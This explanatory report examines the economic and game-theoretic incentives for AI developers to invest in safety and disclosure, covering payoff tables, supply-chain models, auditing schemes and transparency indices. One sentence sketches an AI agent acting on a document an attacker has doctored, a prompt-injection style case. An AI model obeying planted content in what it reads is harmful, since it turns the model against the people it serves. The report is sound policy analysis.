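# Incentives for AI developers to prioritise safety and transparency, and the basis for public confidence

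## What would it mean for developers to put safety first, and for the public to trust them?

General-purpose AI models learn from very large collections of text and other data, and can then write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies train the most capable ones, called frontier models. These companies decide how long to test a model before release, which uses to block and how much to tell outsiders about its dangers. Longer testing, tighter restrictions and fuller disclosure take time or money, and much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on people who had no part in making it.

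Here, a developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models and releases them or uses them itself. A workable definition of putting safety first is that the developer accepts setbacks, such as a late release, a lost customer or an embarrassing admission, when the alternative is serious danger to other people. The definition can't require removing every risk, since nobody knows how to do that. Outsiders rarely see a developer accept such setbacks for safety. Safety and profit usually favour the same decisions, because a model that deletes its customers' files sells badly, so a careful company and a careless one usually look much alike.

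### The parties

Developers earn money from individual users and from businesses that build the models into their own products. Investors pay for training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks. Governments write laws, buy AI systems and sometimes ask for voluntary promises, as the United States did with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Evaluators test what a model can do. Auditors check whether what a company says about itself is true, which requires access to information the public can't see. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, observed that much of the knowledge about harms from AI came from academic researchers and investigative journalists, who had limited access to the systems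 and often got a hostile reception from the developers.

Everyone on this list has some dealings with the developer or some power over it. The economic analysis of the problem starts with bystanders, who have neither.

### The factory and the used car

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than those who decide to cause it. *Externalities*, an International Monetary Fund explainer (Helbling, 2017), uses the standard example of pollution. A factory owner weighs direct costs against profits but leaves out the neighbours' medical bills and the lost tourism, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner had to pay for them. A government can correct this with a tax equal to the harm. The owner and the neighbours can also bargain, but Helbling notes that this works only where property rights are clear, bargaining costs little and both sides are well informed.

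An AI model can harm people in the same way. If someone uses one to make sexual images of a real person without consent, the victim is harmed even if they never bought anything from the developer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a business example in which an AI agent, a model that takes actions on someone's behalf, acts on a document that an attacker has doctored, and the loss may fall on the other party to the deal. Bargaining won't solve this problem, because the victims are scattered and mostly don't know in advance that they will be victims.

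Many AI failures hurt the paying customer, and the market can correct these if customers can see what they are buying. Economists use the term "information asymmetry" for cases where the seller knows more than buyers and the public about a product's quality or danger. The classic treatment is George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars, which Econlib summarises. Suppose half the used cars on sale are sound and worth $10,000 to a buyer, while the other half are "lemons" worth $4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer at most the average, $7,000, so an owner who wants at least $8,000 for a sound car keeps it. Most of the cars left are then lemons, and buyers lower their offers until only lemons are sold, which hurts honest sellers as well as buyers.

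AI developers know what data they used, what went wrong during development and how the model did in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a small artificial market to test how a lack of such information affects users. Participants worked through three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each round could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Each system had an accuracy score and a score for the quality of its data. Participants who saw neither score used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned little from experience. Showing the accuracy score alone improved people's choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. People who saw both scores avoided the bad systems, but they handed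 over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

So partial information can help a good deal, at least when buyers are choosing for their own benefit. The experiment does not show whether they would pay extra to protect strangers, and there is theoretical reason to doubt it, because a customer who learns that a model makes it easier to defraud other people may still buy it. This is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that when the harm to others is large and the information gap is wide, disclosure alone will not restore the incentive for safety, and liability has to restore it.

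Unlike Akerlof's used-car seller, who knows the car is a lemon, an AI developer often doesn't know how dangerous its own model is. Computer scientists cannot yet give firm numerical assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and test scores poorly predict how a model will behave in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed. A developer can disclose only what it has found out, and if it expects to have to publish bad news, it has a motive not to look for it.

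### One model from training to release

Most AI safety terms apply to a particular stage of a model's development or use, so they are easiest to learn by following one model through those stages. This section follows an imaginary model called Heron.

Before Heron exists, its developer has published a safety framework, a policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of danger. These frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments. For example, if a model can give novices meaningful help in making and using biological or chemical weapons, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Some frameworks go further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework at which the company halts development until its safeguards catch up. Unlike safety rules in aviation or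 nuclear power, the frameworks seldom put a number on the risk a developer may accept.

During and after training, the developer runs safety evaluations, which test whether the model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. A model may know how to break into a computer network but almost never try. The developer tests several saved versions of Heron, including one without safeguards, which gives the best idea of what a determined criminal could get out of it. Some of the testing is red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and look for weaknesses that a fixed test would miss. The developer's own staff do most of this work. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, with outside testers such as the research organisation METR contributing some.

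Then someone has to decide whether to launch, and with what restrictions. Anthropic judged that this model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The company released the model in two forms, one for general use with extra blocks on risky topics and one with looser limits for vetted users. Such blocks can make a product worse, and Anthropic accepted this for the sake of safety in a small, visible way when it launched an earlier model, Fable 5. It sent risky requests to a weaker model, and a company executive told Axios that some legitimate scientific and security work might be sent there too (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

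Heron's developer publishes a system card on release day. This document, which some companies call a model card, reports the model's tests, limits and safeguards. It is one form of disclosure, which covers any information about a model or a company that the developer makes public, by choice or because a law such as California's SB 53 requires it. Readers still have to take much of the card on trust. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest test results because these depended on internal tools, private methods or very large amounts of computing power. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

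An audit could happen at any of these stages. In an audit, an outside party with access to non-public information checks a company's safety claims and practices. Heron's auditor might read the test logs, interview staff and confirm that the company released the same version it tested. The audit might also cover more than Heron. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits should cover the whole organisation, including models that a company uses internally and never sells, because an evaluator could examine one product perfectly and miss a danger elsewhere in the company. The paper also proposes four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception, but nobody can yet carry out such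 an audit.

Things go wrong after AI systems are released. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted in a way that could have caused it. Incident reporting means recording these events and sharing the records with people who can learn from them.

### Trust, and whether anyone has earned it

Discussions of public confidence in AI often confuse trust with trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude that one person has towards another, and trustworthiness as a property of the person who is trusted. Opinion polls can measure how much the public trusts AI developers, but they can't show whether developers deserve that trust.

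In her public talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill breaks trustworthiness into competence, honesty and reliability, and insists that the answer to "do you trust them?" should be "to do what?" She might trust a schoolteacher to teach reading but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, someone could trust a developer to build an excellent programming assistant but not to publish a test result that threatened a launch. That doubt is about the developer's honesty, so evidence of its competence doesn't resolve it.

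It also matters whom or what a person trusts. Avin and colleagues note that trust in a technology rests mainly on competence and reliability, whereas trust in people and institutions also depends on motives and integrity. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, goes further and holds that machinery can only be relied on, while trust proper is for things with wills, among which she counts firms and government bodies. Surveys can ask about the two separately. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) has one set of questions about chatbots, robots and other products and another about companies, including whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits. People can also trust a regulator, and sometimes their confidence rests mainly on that. Most airline passengers have no opinion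 about the company that built the plane, but they board because they believe that a competent authority would have grounded it if it were unsafe.

O'Neill calls the aim of having more trust "stupid", and cites the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings. The aim should be well-placed trust, which people give to trustworthy parties and withhold from others. The table shows what is at stake in each combination of trust and trustworthiness.

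| | The public trusts the developer | The public does not trust the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer is trustworthy** | Well-placed trust: people gain from useful systems, and care wins the developer customers | Missed benefit: people avoid systems that would have helped them, and care wins the developer nothing |
| **The developer is not trustworthy** | Misplaced trust: people run dangers they haven't noticed, and the developer profits from neglect | Well-placed distrust: people stay away or demand safeguards, and neglect loses the developer customers |

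A publicity campaign that raised trust in all developers equally would move people from the right-hand column to the left in both rows. Whether this helped overall would depend on how many developers are in each row and how bad the worst failure could be. People can usually make up for a missed benefit later, but they can't recover from some accidents.

Even when the public trusts a careful developer, the match between trust and trustworthiness can be fragile. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* separates well-grounded trust, whose target is trustworthy, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. People who trust a careful developer because they like its advertisements have well-grounded trust that isn't justified, and they will probably go on trusting the developer if it becomes careless.

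### Why outsiders find it hard to judge

Avin and colleagues, who included researchers from universities and OpenAI, tried to explain in 2021 why good evidence was so scarce. More than 80 organisations had by then adopted AI ethics principles, but a commitment to "security" or "fairness" does not specify what a developer has to do. Technical standards that would specify it were often missing, so experts had to examine each system in the setting where people used it. The experts best placed to do this worked for the developer and might have little incentive to investigate harms their employer caused. Experts who cooperated across companies could face antitrust problems. Companies should not publish some of the evidence, such as users' private data. And a company that disclosed its failures would harm its reputation relative to rivals that stayed silent.

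Avin and colleagues propose two groups of remedies. Some help developers follow good practice, for instance by keeping records that an auditor could use later. The rest give outsiders a reason to check: third-party audits, payments to people who find flaws, and schemes for sharing incidents. The paper mostly leaves developers' motives out of scope, which is a real limitation because whether a company would take a loss for the sake of safety depends largely on its motives. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* condenses a longer work by 59 authors, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which similarly cautions that making verifiable claims is only part of trustworthy development. A developer could prove some claims about its model while withholding other facts about it.

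Since 2021, system cards have become common practice, many leading developers have adopted safety frameworks, and the European Union and California have begun to require some disclosure by law. These changes have not yet made it easy to tell which companies are careful. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes a market in which buyers, regulators and investors cannot consistently reward trustworthiness, and Brundage and colleagues find that the details of how companies build and safeguard frontier systems are still largely opaque to outsiders.

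A careless company can write a reassuring document about as easily as a careful one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that audits and certificates are valuable because they are hard to fake. O'Neill gives the example of a shop that lets her return socks without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to her, which she counts as very good evidence that it is trustworthy. The promise works because it would ruin a shop that sold bad socks but costs a good shop very little. It is less obvious what the equivalent would be for a company whose worst product failure might injure people who never bought anything from it.

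Avin told the University of Cambridge that developers will have a real incentive to be trustworthy once governments and the public can tell which ones are, and that until then there is "a lot of pressure to cut corners". This seems right, but it assumes that people will act on that knowledge, and customers may not when the danger is to someone else. Better technical methods won't supply the missing incentive either. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods that already exist. Two separate questions follow. What makes it in developers' interest to act safely? And what would let outsiders tell safe conduct from the appearance of it?

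## Why might a developer spend too little on safety?

Companies in most industries have outside incentives to make their products safe. Customers who learn that a product is dangerous stop buying it or pay less for it, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and officials for years also has a reputation to protect. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that AI developers have all these incentives too, but weaker ones.

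Customers can respond only to dangers they know about, and waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor method if the first accident might be irreversible. Developers and regulators also have trouble measuring the danger, so an overconfident developer can underspend in good faith. Courts struggle with harm that many companies cause together, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, and they can't take more from a company than it has. A disaster that does ten times as much damage as the company is worth costs its owners no more than one that just bankrupts it, so Askell and colleagues expect companies to give such extreme cases too little weight. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

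Safety also takes money and time. A developer has to pay for testing and research, and it may have to limit a product's performance or decline to build a profitable one. The biggest drawback may be a delayed release. The first company to market can win customers who later find it inconvenient to switch, and it can hire scarce researchers before its rivals do. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that going first is often not an advantage, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They say they are analysing the more pessimistic cases, in which being early is at least moderately valuable.

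In those cases, competition makes matters worse. If one developer cuts its testing to release sooner, its rivals can catch up by cutting theirs. Once they have all done so, they are back in roughly their old positions, but with more dangerous products. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party expects to gain by not cooperating. A price war has the same structure, except that the public benefits from it.

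Speed matters to drug companies too, but they have not kept cutting safety to get ahead of one another. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that law, liability and customers already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

### Two developers and a payoff table

Imagine two developers who each earn 100. Being careful costs a developer 10. A careless developer saves that 10 and takes 20 of business from a careful rival, but its expected losses from accidents, lost customers and lawsuits are 15. The table gives one developer's earnings in each case.

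| | The rival is careful | The rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer is careful** | 90 | 70 |
| **The developer is careless** | 105 | 85 |

If its rival is careful, a developer earns 105 by being careless and 90 by being careful. If the rival is careless, the developer earns 85 by being careless and 70 by being careful. Being careless earns the developer 15 more in both cases, so two developers who care only about earnings will both be careless and earn 85 each, even though they would each earn 90 if both were careful.

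The table leaves out harm to bystanders. If each careless developer also did 50 of damage to strangers who could not sue, the case for safety would be much stronger, but every number in the table would stay the same.

A penalty can change the developers' choice only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from neglect, which here is 15. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If a regulator detects carelessness 10% of the time, the penalty must be above 150. At 50% detection, it must be above 30. A developer that earns 100 may be unable to pay 150, and laws often cap fines, so it is hard to make up for a low chance of detection with a bigger fine. Audits matter partly because they can raise that chance.

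Askell and colleagues write the developer's choice in a more general form. Let p be the probability that the rival is careful. Being careful is then the better choice when

p × 90 + (1 − p) × 70 > p × 105 + (1 − p) × 85.

With these numbers, the condition never holds. The paper identifies five factors that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to a term in the formula.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example |
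|---|---|---|
| High trust | The developer expects its rival to be careful | p rises |
| Shared upside | Both do well if both are careful | 90 rises |
| Low exposure | Being the only careful one costs little | 70 rises |
| Low advantage | Being the only careless one gains little | 105 falls |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both are careless | 85 falls |

Trust between the developers won't help unless the payoffs change first, because a developer's payoff is 15 higher if it is careless, even when its rival is certain to be careful. Customers who pay extra for safety raise the two payoffs for being careful, while liability and fines lower the two payoffs for being careless.

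Repeated competition can also encourage care. Suppose the two developers compete year after year, and each stays careful until the other is caught neglecting safety. A developer that cheats gains 15 once. After that, both are careless, and it earns 85 a year instead of 90. Three such years wipe out the gain, so a patient developer would rather stay careful. But this works only if rivals can see each other's neglect and the competition lasts long enough for the later losses to outweigh the gain. Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single round, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

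### Who in the supply chain pays for safety

Many people use AI models through another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot. The developer and the agency can both spend money on making the chatbot safe, but each would prefer the other to do it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this situation with one upstream provider (the developer) and several competing downstream firms that build on its model.

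The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates an access fee with each firm separately. The firms add safety training of their own and finally compete for customers. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / N^β, where N = k + n^ρ.

Here a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and b sets how much a firm loses through imperfect safety training. N is the effective amount of safety data, combining the firm's own data, k, with the provider's, n. The exponent β determines how quickly more data reduces accidents. If β is 0.5, a firm must quadruple N to halve the avoidable part of its costs. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general data suits a particular business less well than the firm's own. If ρ is also 0.5, then 10,000 of the provider's examples are as useful to the travel agency as 100 of its own, but the provider's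 examples help every firm at once.

In the basic model, the provider may invest too little in safety because it suffers no reputational damage or liability from accidents, so its only reward for safety is a higher access fee. It negotiates that fee after it has already spent the money, and it captures only part of the value it has created. The firms buying access might collectively be willing to pay for more safety training, but each negotiates alone and no such deal emerges.

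Competition among downstream firms favours safety. A travel agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can undercut its rivals and take their customers. Some of its gain is its rivals' loss, so firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. However, Tsoy adds that fiercer competition also shrinks profits, which can leave firms with less reason to invest.

In the payoff table, by contrast, competition made developers careless. The two results are compatible because the effect of competition depends on who pays for accidents. Tsoy's travel agency pays for its chatbot's mistakes, so safety cuts its costs. The developer in the table wins more business by skipping safety than it loses through accidents. More competition therefore improves safety when the company bears the harm, but probably reduces it when the harm falls on others or arrives much later.

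Tsoy limits the analysis to lower-impact errors, which become steadily rarer as training data grows, and excludes catastrophic risk. A smooth curve may describe a chatbot's bad legal advice reasonably well, but it is no guide to how much a company would spend to prevent a disaster that has never happened. Within these limits, and with perfect enforcement, a minimum safety standard never reduces total investment. Fines for accidents raise investment by increasing b, and subsidies raise it by making safety work cheaper. Very strict standards could lead firms to abandon the model or the provider to leave the market.

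### Can a weak rule make things worse?

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reached a less encouraging conclusion about minimum standards. In the simplest version of their model, the developer is again the generalist and brings a technology to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety, and each one's costs grow with the square of its contribution to safety.

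In the paper's numerical example, the two companies together reach a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. When a regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, the level drops to 0.49, even though the pair had already exceeded that. If they split revenue equally, each company contributes 0.25 before the rule and makes a profit of 0.1875. After the rule, the generalist can contribute nothing, because it knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 or leave the market. The specialist complies because it still makes a profit, though only about 0.005, while the generalist's profit rises to 0.245.

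Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some weak rule backfires whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. A rule can have this effect only if it sets a floor below the unregulated level of safety and doesn't apply to the generalist. With floors of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist's final product, safety doubles and, under an equal split, each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not achieve this through a private promise, because the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it had agreed, but the law makes the promise binding. For the same reason, the two developers in the payoff table might welcome a rule that held them both to 90, and companies have a selfish reason to call for regulation.

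Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the deal probably matters too. Laufer's generalist agrees its share of the revenue before doing any work, so it can skimp on safety and keep the same percentage. Tsoy's provider negotiates after its safety work is done, and gets a lower fee if its model is less safe. Tsoy's model better fits a business that buys access to a finished model, while Laufer's better fits a partnership that fixes revenue shares in advance. In both models, rules that apply to the developer as well as its customers look like the safer choice.

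### Games of users, developers and regulators

In the models so far, every company works out its best move in advance. Evolutionary game theory makes the weaker assumption that players in a large group each follow a simple strategy, sometimes compare results with another player, and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Occasionally a player tries a different strategy at random. Researchers then calculate which strategies survive in the long run.

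*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with three groups. Users adopt AI or refuse it, developers make it safe or unsafe, and regulators enforce the rules or don't. In the paper's main settings, a developer earns 4 when users adopt its product. Safety costs it 0.5, and an active regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5. A developer therefore earns more by being safe only if regulators are active more than a third of the time. This is the same rule as in the payoff table, with different numbers.

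But regulators have their own interests too. A regulator also earns 4 when users adopt AI, for instance through taxes on sales, and in one setting enforcement reduces its payoff by 0.5. If users adopt AI regardless of what the regulator does, and developers are behaving well, the regulator earns 4 without enforcement and 3.5 with it. It stops enforcing, and developers then have no reason to stay careful. If users instead adopt AI only when the regulator has a reputation for enforcement, a regulator that doesn't enforce earns nothing, so users' conditional trust gives it a reason to enforce. That incentive disappears if enforcement reduces its payoff by 5, which is more than it gains from adoption, unless it receives an extra reward for catching offenders.

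Buscemi and colleagues also had language models play the three roles. Agents built on GPT-4o and Mistral Large were more inclined to distrust and to break the rules than the theory predicts. In single-round games, making trust conditional on the regulator's reputation encouraged cooperation among the GPT-4o agents, but trust stayed low among the Mistral agents. The implications for real companies are unclear, since the difference between the two models suggests that the experiment partly measures their training.

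Users in this game can reward safety only if they know which developers are safe, and finding out takes effort. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) focuses on that effort. It defines trust by behaviour: a user who trusts a developer checks on it less often. Each user meets a developer for ten rounds. Some users always adopt and never check, and some never adopt. Others check every round and leave after they see unsafe conduct. Some check until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, then check a quarter of the time. Others stay away after three unsafe rounds but occasionally look again.

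The game has three simple long-run outcomes: developers make unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that everybody uses, or safe AI that is widely used. Bashir and colleagues conclude that the safe outcome arises when the penalty for unsafe conduct exceeds the extra cost of safety and it remains practical for users to check at least occasionally.

In one set of the paper's simulations, a developer earns 4 per round from adoption, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for neglecting it is 0.1. A careless developer therefore earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, while a careful one earns 3.5. A user who checks gives the careless developer one round of business and then nothing, which averages 0.39 over the ten rounds. If every user starts out willing to adopt, carelessness is more profitable only when more than about 89% of users never check, so roughly one user in nine checking is enough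 to protect the rest.

Users have a collective action problem of their own. Checking has a cost, and a user who skips it still gets a safe product as long as enough others keep checking. In the simulations, developers became fully careful when the cost of checking was low, even though the penalty was below the cost of safety, so the paper's stated conditions may be somewhat stricter than necessary. At a checking cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles as users relaxed, developers exploited them, and users became vigilant again. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers became careless, and adoption collapsed.

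Users' trust gives a developer reason to invest in safety when it depends on the developer's conduct and users withdraw it after bad conduct, but reason to neglect safety when users give it regardless. Even with better-informed users, wide use of unsafe AI is stable when the AI still benefits its user and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. Bashir and colleagues count only harm to the user, but the condition also fits a customer who keeps buying a model that makes it easier to defraud other people. That customer could check the model every day and still have no selfish reason to stop using it, so the penalty has to provide nearly all of the developer's incentive to prevent such harm.

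### Paying the people who check

Individual users have little reason to check developers enough, but somebody else could check for them. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators to the game. A commentator can pay to investigate a developer and give an accurate recommendation, or save the money and guess. Accurate recommendations improve the commentator's reputation and wrong ones damage it.

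If users follow the recommendations, investigation pays when

(chance that a guess is wrong) × (reward for being right + cost of being wrong) > cost of investigating.

Suppose a commentator who guesses is wrong half the time, gains 1 from being right and loses 1 from being wrong. Investigating is then worthwhile if it costs less than 1. If it costs 5, the gain and the loss must add up to more than 10. When reporting on developers is reliable, they make safe products even without active regulators, so regulators stop investing in enforcement. When commentators gain little from being right and lose little from being wrong, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development increases.

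This is encouraging for countries that have little AI regulation, but the model optimistically assumes that an investigation always reveals the truth if the commentator pays for it. Avin and colleagues described reporters who had limited access and faced hostile developers. In the model, these obstacles correspond to a high cost of investigation, and media scrutiny fails as a substitute for regulation when that cost is high.

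Auditors can get better access, but they also need a reason to use it well. Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Both eyes open*, study a government that wants thorough audits but can't tell a thorough auditor from a lazy one. Thorough auditors have higher costs, so without support the lazy ones outcompete them. Bova and colleagues show that paying auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they catch doesn't solve this, because companies in their model can see how good their auditor is and behave well under a thorough one. The thorough auditor then catches nobody, earns no bounty and stops investing in better methods, so companies go back to being unsafe.

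Their alternative is to pay every auditor and take the money back from any that missed unsafe conduct it should have caught. Thorough auditors that deter misconduct therefore keep their pay. If lazy auditors catch nothing, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough. In the simulations, that cost was 1, the payment was 1.2, and a thorough auditor caught 60% of unsafe companies. Many auditors became thorough, but not all, because they tended to grow complacent once companies behaved. The scheme also needs a government that monitors incidents well enough to discover what auditors missed.

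The paper also considers when stricter audits are desirable. It describes a "dilemma zone", in which society would be better off if companies took care, but companies left to themselves wouldn't take care. Outside this zone, when the risk is low and caution causes long delays, audits can slow down useful work for little benefit. A government won't know in advance whether a new model falls inside the zone. The safest conclusion is probably that paying by the number of offenders caught is a bad way to fund deterrence, which depends much less on the exact level of risk.

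### When developers know how close their rivals are

Much of this theory favours more information, because users need it to reward safety and developers need it to trust one another. An older model gives a reason for caution about one kind of information. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a contest to build the first AI, assuming that the first one will be immensely powerful. According to the EA Forum's *AI race*, each team in the model has a given capability, and the reasoning applies to any technology where the winner takes a disproportionate share and teams can speed up by relaxing their precautions.

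The danger grows with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, roughly how much each would hate to see another win. Both effects are strongest when risk-taking matters more than skill. Surprisingly, *Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

A team that knows its rival is one month behind will expect to lose the race if it runs a three-month safety test. If it had no idea where its rival stood, skipping the test might gain it nothing, so it would have less reason to take the risk. A leader that learns it is two years ahead may instead feel less pressure to cut safety. In the model, knowing rivals' progress increases danger overall, because the added risk in close races outweighs the added caution when one team is far ahead.

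Developers still have reason to be transparent about safety. A developer that proves it has tested its model thoroughly gives its rivals a reason to do the same, and Askell and colleagues count this sort of openness among the ways to build trust. News that it is about to overtake them, however, gives them a reason to hurry. The two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, because a report on a model's dangerous capabilities also shows how capable it is. But rivals can test released models themselves, so a safety report on one probably gives away little, and the warning applies more to news about unreleased models.

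### What the models leave out

The payoffs in these models are assumed rather than estimated from developers' accounts. The models can therefore show what follows from given conditions, but they can't be used to measure how much any real developer underspends. Most also allow only two levels of care, whereas real companies can do slightly more or less testing. The evolutionary games have a further weakness for frontier AI because they typically assume 50 or 100 companies that copy one another. When Bova and colleagues reduced the number of AI companies to about ten, the benefits of paying auditors shrank.

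A larger omission is any motive besides profit. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, though they say plainly that they don't believe it. Many founders, investors and employees care whether their work hurts others. Askell and colleagues argue that such motives generally favour safety and rarely oppose it, which would make the profit-only model a worst case. They also warn that describing companies as pure profit-seekers can be self-fulfilling.

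The payoff table allows a rough test of this argument. Suppose the people who run a developer would give up 20 to avoid endangering strangers. Against a careful rival, carelessness is then worth 85 to them instead of 105, while being careful is worth 90. Against a careless rival, carelessness is worth 65 instead of 85, while being careful is worth 70. Being careful is better in both cases, without a regulator having to detect anything. A willingness to give up just over 15 would have the same effect as a penalty of 150 with a 10% chance of detection.

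However, the same people may also believe that the world will be in danger if a careless rival takes the lead. Suppose they count that outcome as a loss of 30. Being the only careful developer is now worth 40 to them, and joining in the carelessness is worth 65. They will still be careful if they expect their rival to be, but by the calculation from the payoff table, they must now be more than 83% sure of it. Below that threshold, their concern for the world leads them to neglect safety, and the worse they think of their competitors, the stronger this effect is.

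This is the enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and here it arises without selfishness. So the claim that good motives rarely push against safety seems too optimistic, at least for developers who believe both that AI is dangerous and that their rivals are reckless. OpenAI tried to address this problem in 2018 with a commitment, quoted by Askell and colleagues, to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Such a promise makes losing less frightening, provided that the developer making it can recognise a safety-conscious rival.

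## What do developers disclose, and what makes them disclose more?

A developer that takes more care than its rivals has good reason to publish the evidence, because otherwise customers can't tell it from the careless ones. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, almost every seller in a market ends up with the same reason to disclose. Dranove and Jin (2010) call this the "unraveling result" in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the research.

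Suppose four developers' models are worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to a customer who knows how safe each one is. If nobody publishes anything, customers will pay the average, 70, for any of them. The best developer can get 100 by publishing, so it does. Customers then know that a silent developer is one of the other three, and they offer 60. The second developer publishes to get 80, the offer to silent developers falls to 50, and the third publishes to get 60. Only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can now infer from its silence that its model is worth 40.

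In Akerlof's model of the used-car market, honest sellers leave because they can't prove that their cars are sound. If they can prove it at little expense, and buyers can check the proof, the sellers of bad cars lose out instead, and the government doesn't need to require disclosure.

If publishing costs each developer 15, the first two still gain by publishing. The third would be left with 45, less than the 50 it can get by staying silent alongside the worst. But if customers assumed that any silent developer was the worst one and offered only 40, the third would publish too. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) makes the general point that a cost prevents full disclosure only if it is large enough to offset the benefit. Disclosure therefore depends as much on how suspicious customers are of silence as on the cost.

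### Where the argument fails for AI

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the basic result. None of them holds fully for frontier AI.

| Assumption | The situation in AI |
|---|---|
| Quality has one clear scale | Safety has many parts, and a model can be good at one and bad at another |
| Sellers know their own quality | Developers often don't know how dangerous their models are |
| Disclosure costs nothing | It can help rivals, criminals and people who are suing the developer |
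| Sellers don't react to one another | A few frontier developers watch each other closely |
| Buyers pay for any improvement | Customers may not pay to protect strangers |
| Buyers all want the same thing | A bank and a teenager need different things from a chatbot |
| Buyers read silence correctly | Many probably don't |
| Buyers know the range of quality on offer | Nobody can say how far apart the safest and least safe models are |

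In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested how people interpret silence, using a simple game in which one player could choose whether to reveal private information to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback, and those who withheld information had, on average, correctly predicted how the others would react. Customers of an AI developer rarely get that kind of feedback about severe risks, because an undisclosed danger may not become apparent for years.

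Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette manufacturers, who were all reluctant to publish the long-term harm of smoking even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. A company that disclosed that its cigarettes were slightly safer would have won customers from its rivals, but it would also have reminded customers that all cigarettes are deadly. A frontier developer with a slightly safer model might withhold safety information for the same reason.

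### A hundred questions for each company

The most detailed evidence on what developers publish comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have run since 2023. ("Foundation model" is another term for a general-purpose AI model.) It has 100 questions, called indicators, each worth one point if the company has made enough information public. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 questions cover the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Topics include how much computing power the final training run took, whether the developer tested the model's risks before release and published the results when it released the model, and its policy for protecting whistleblowers.

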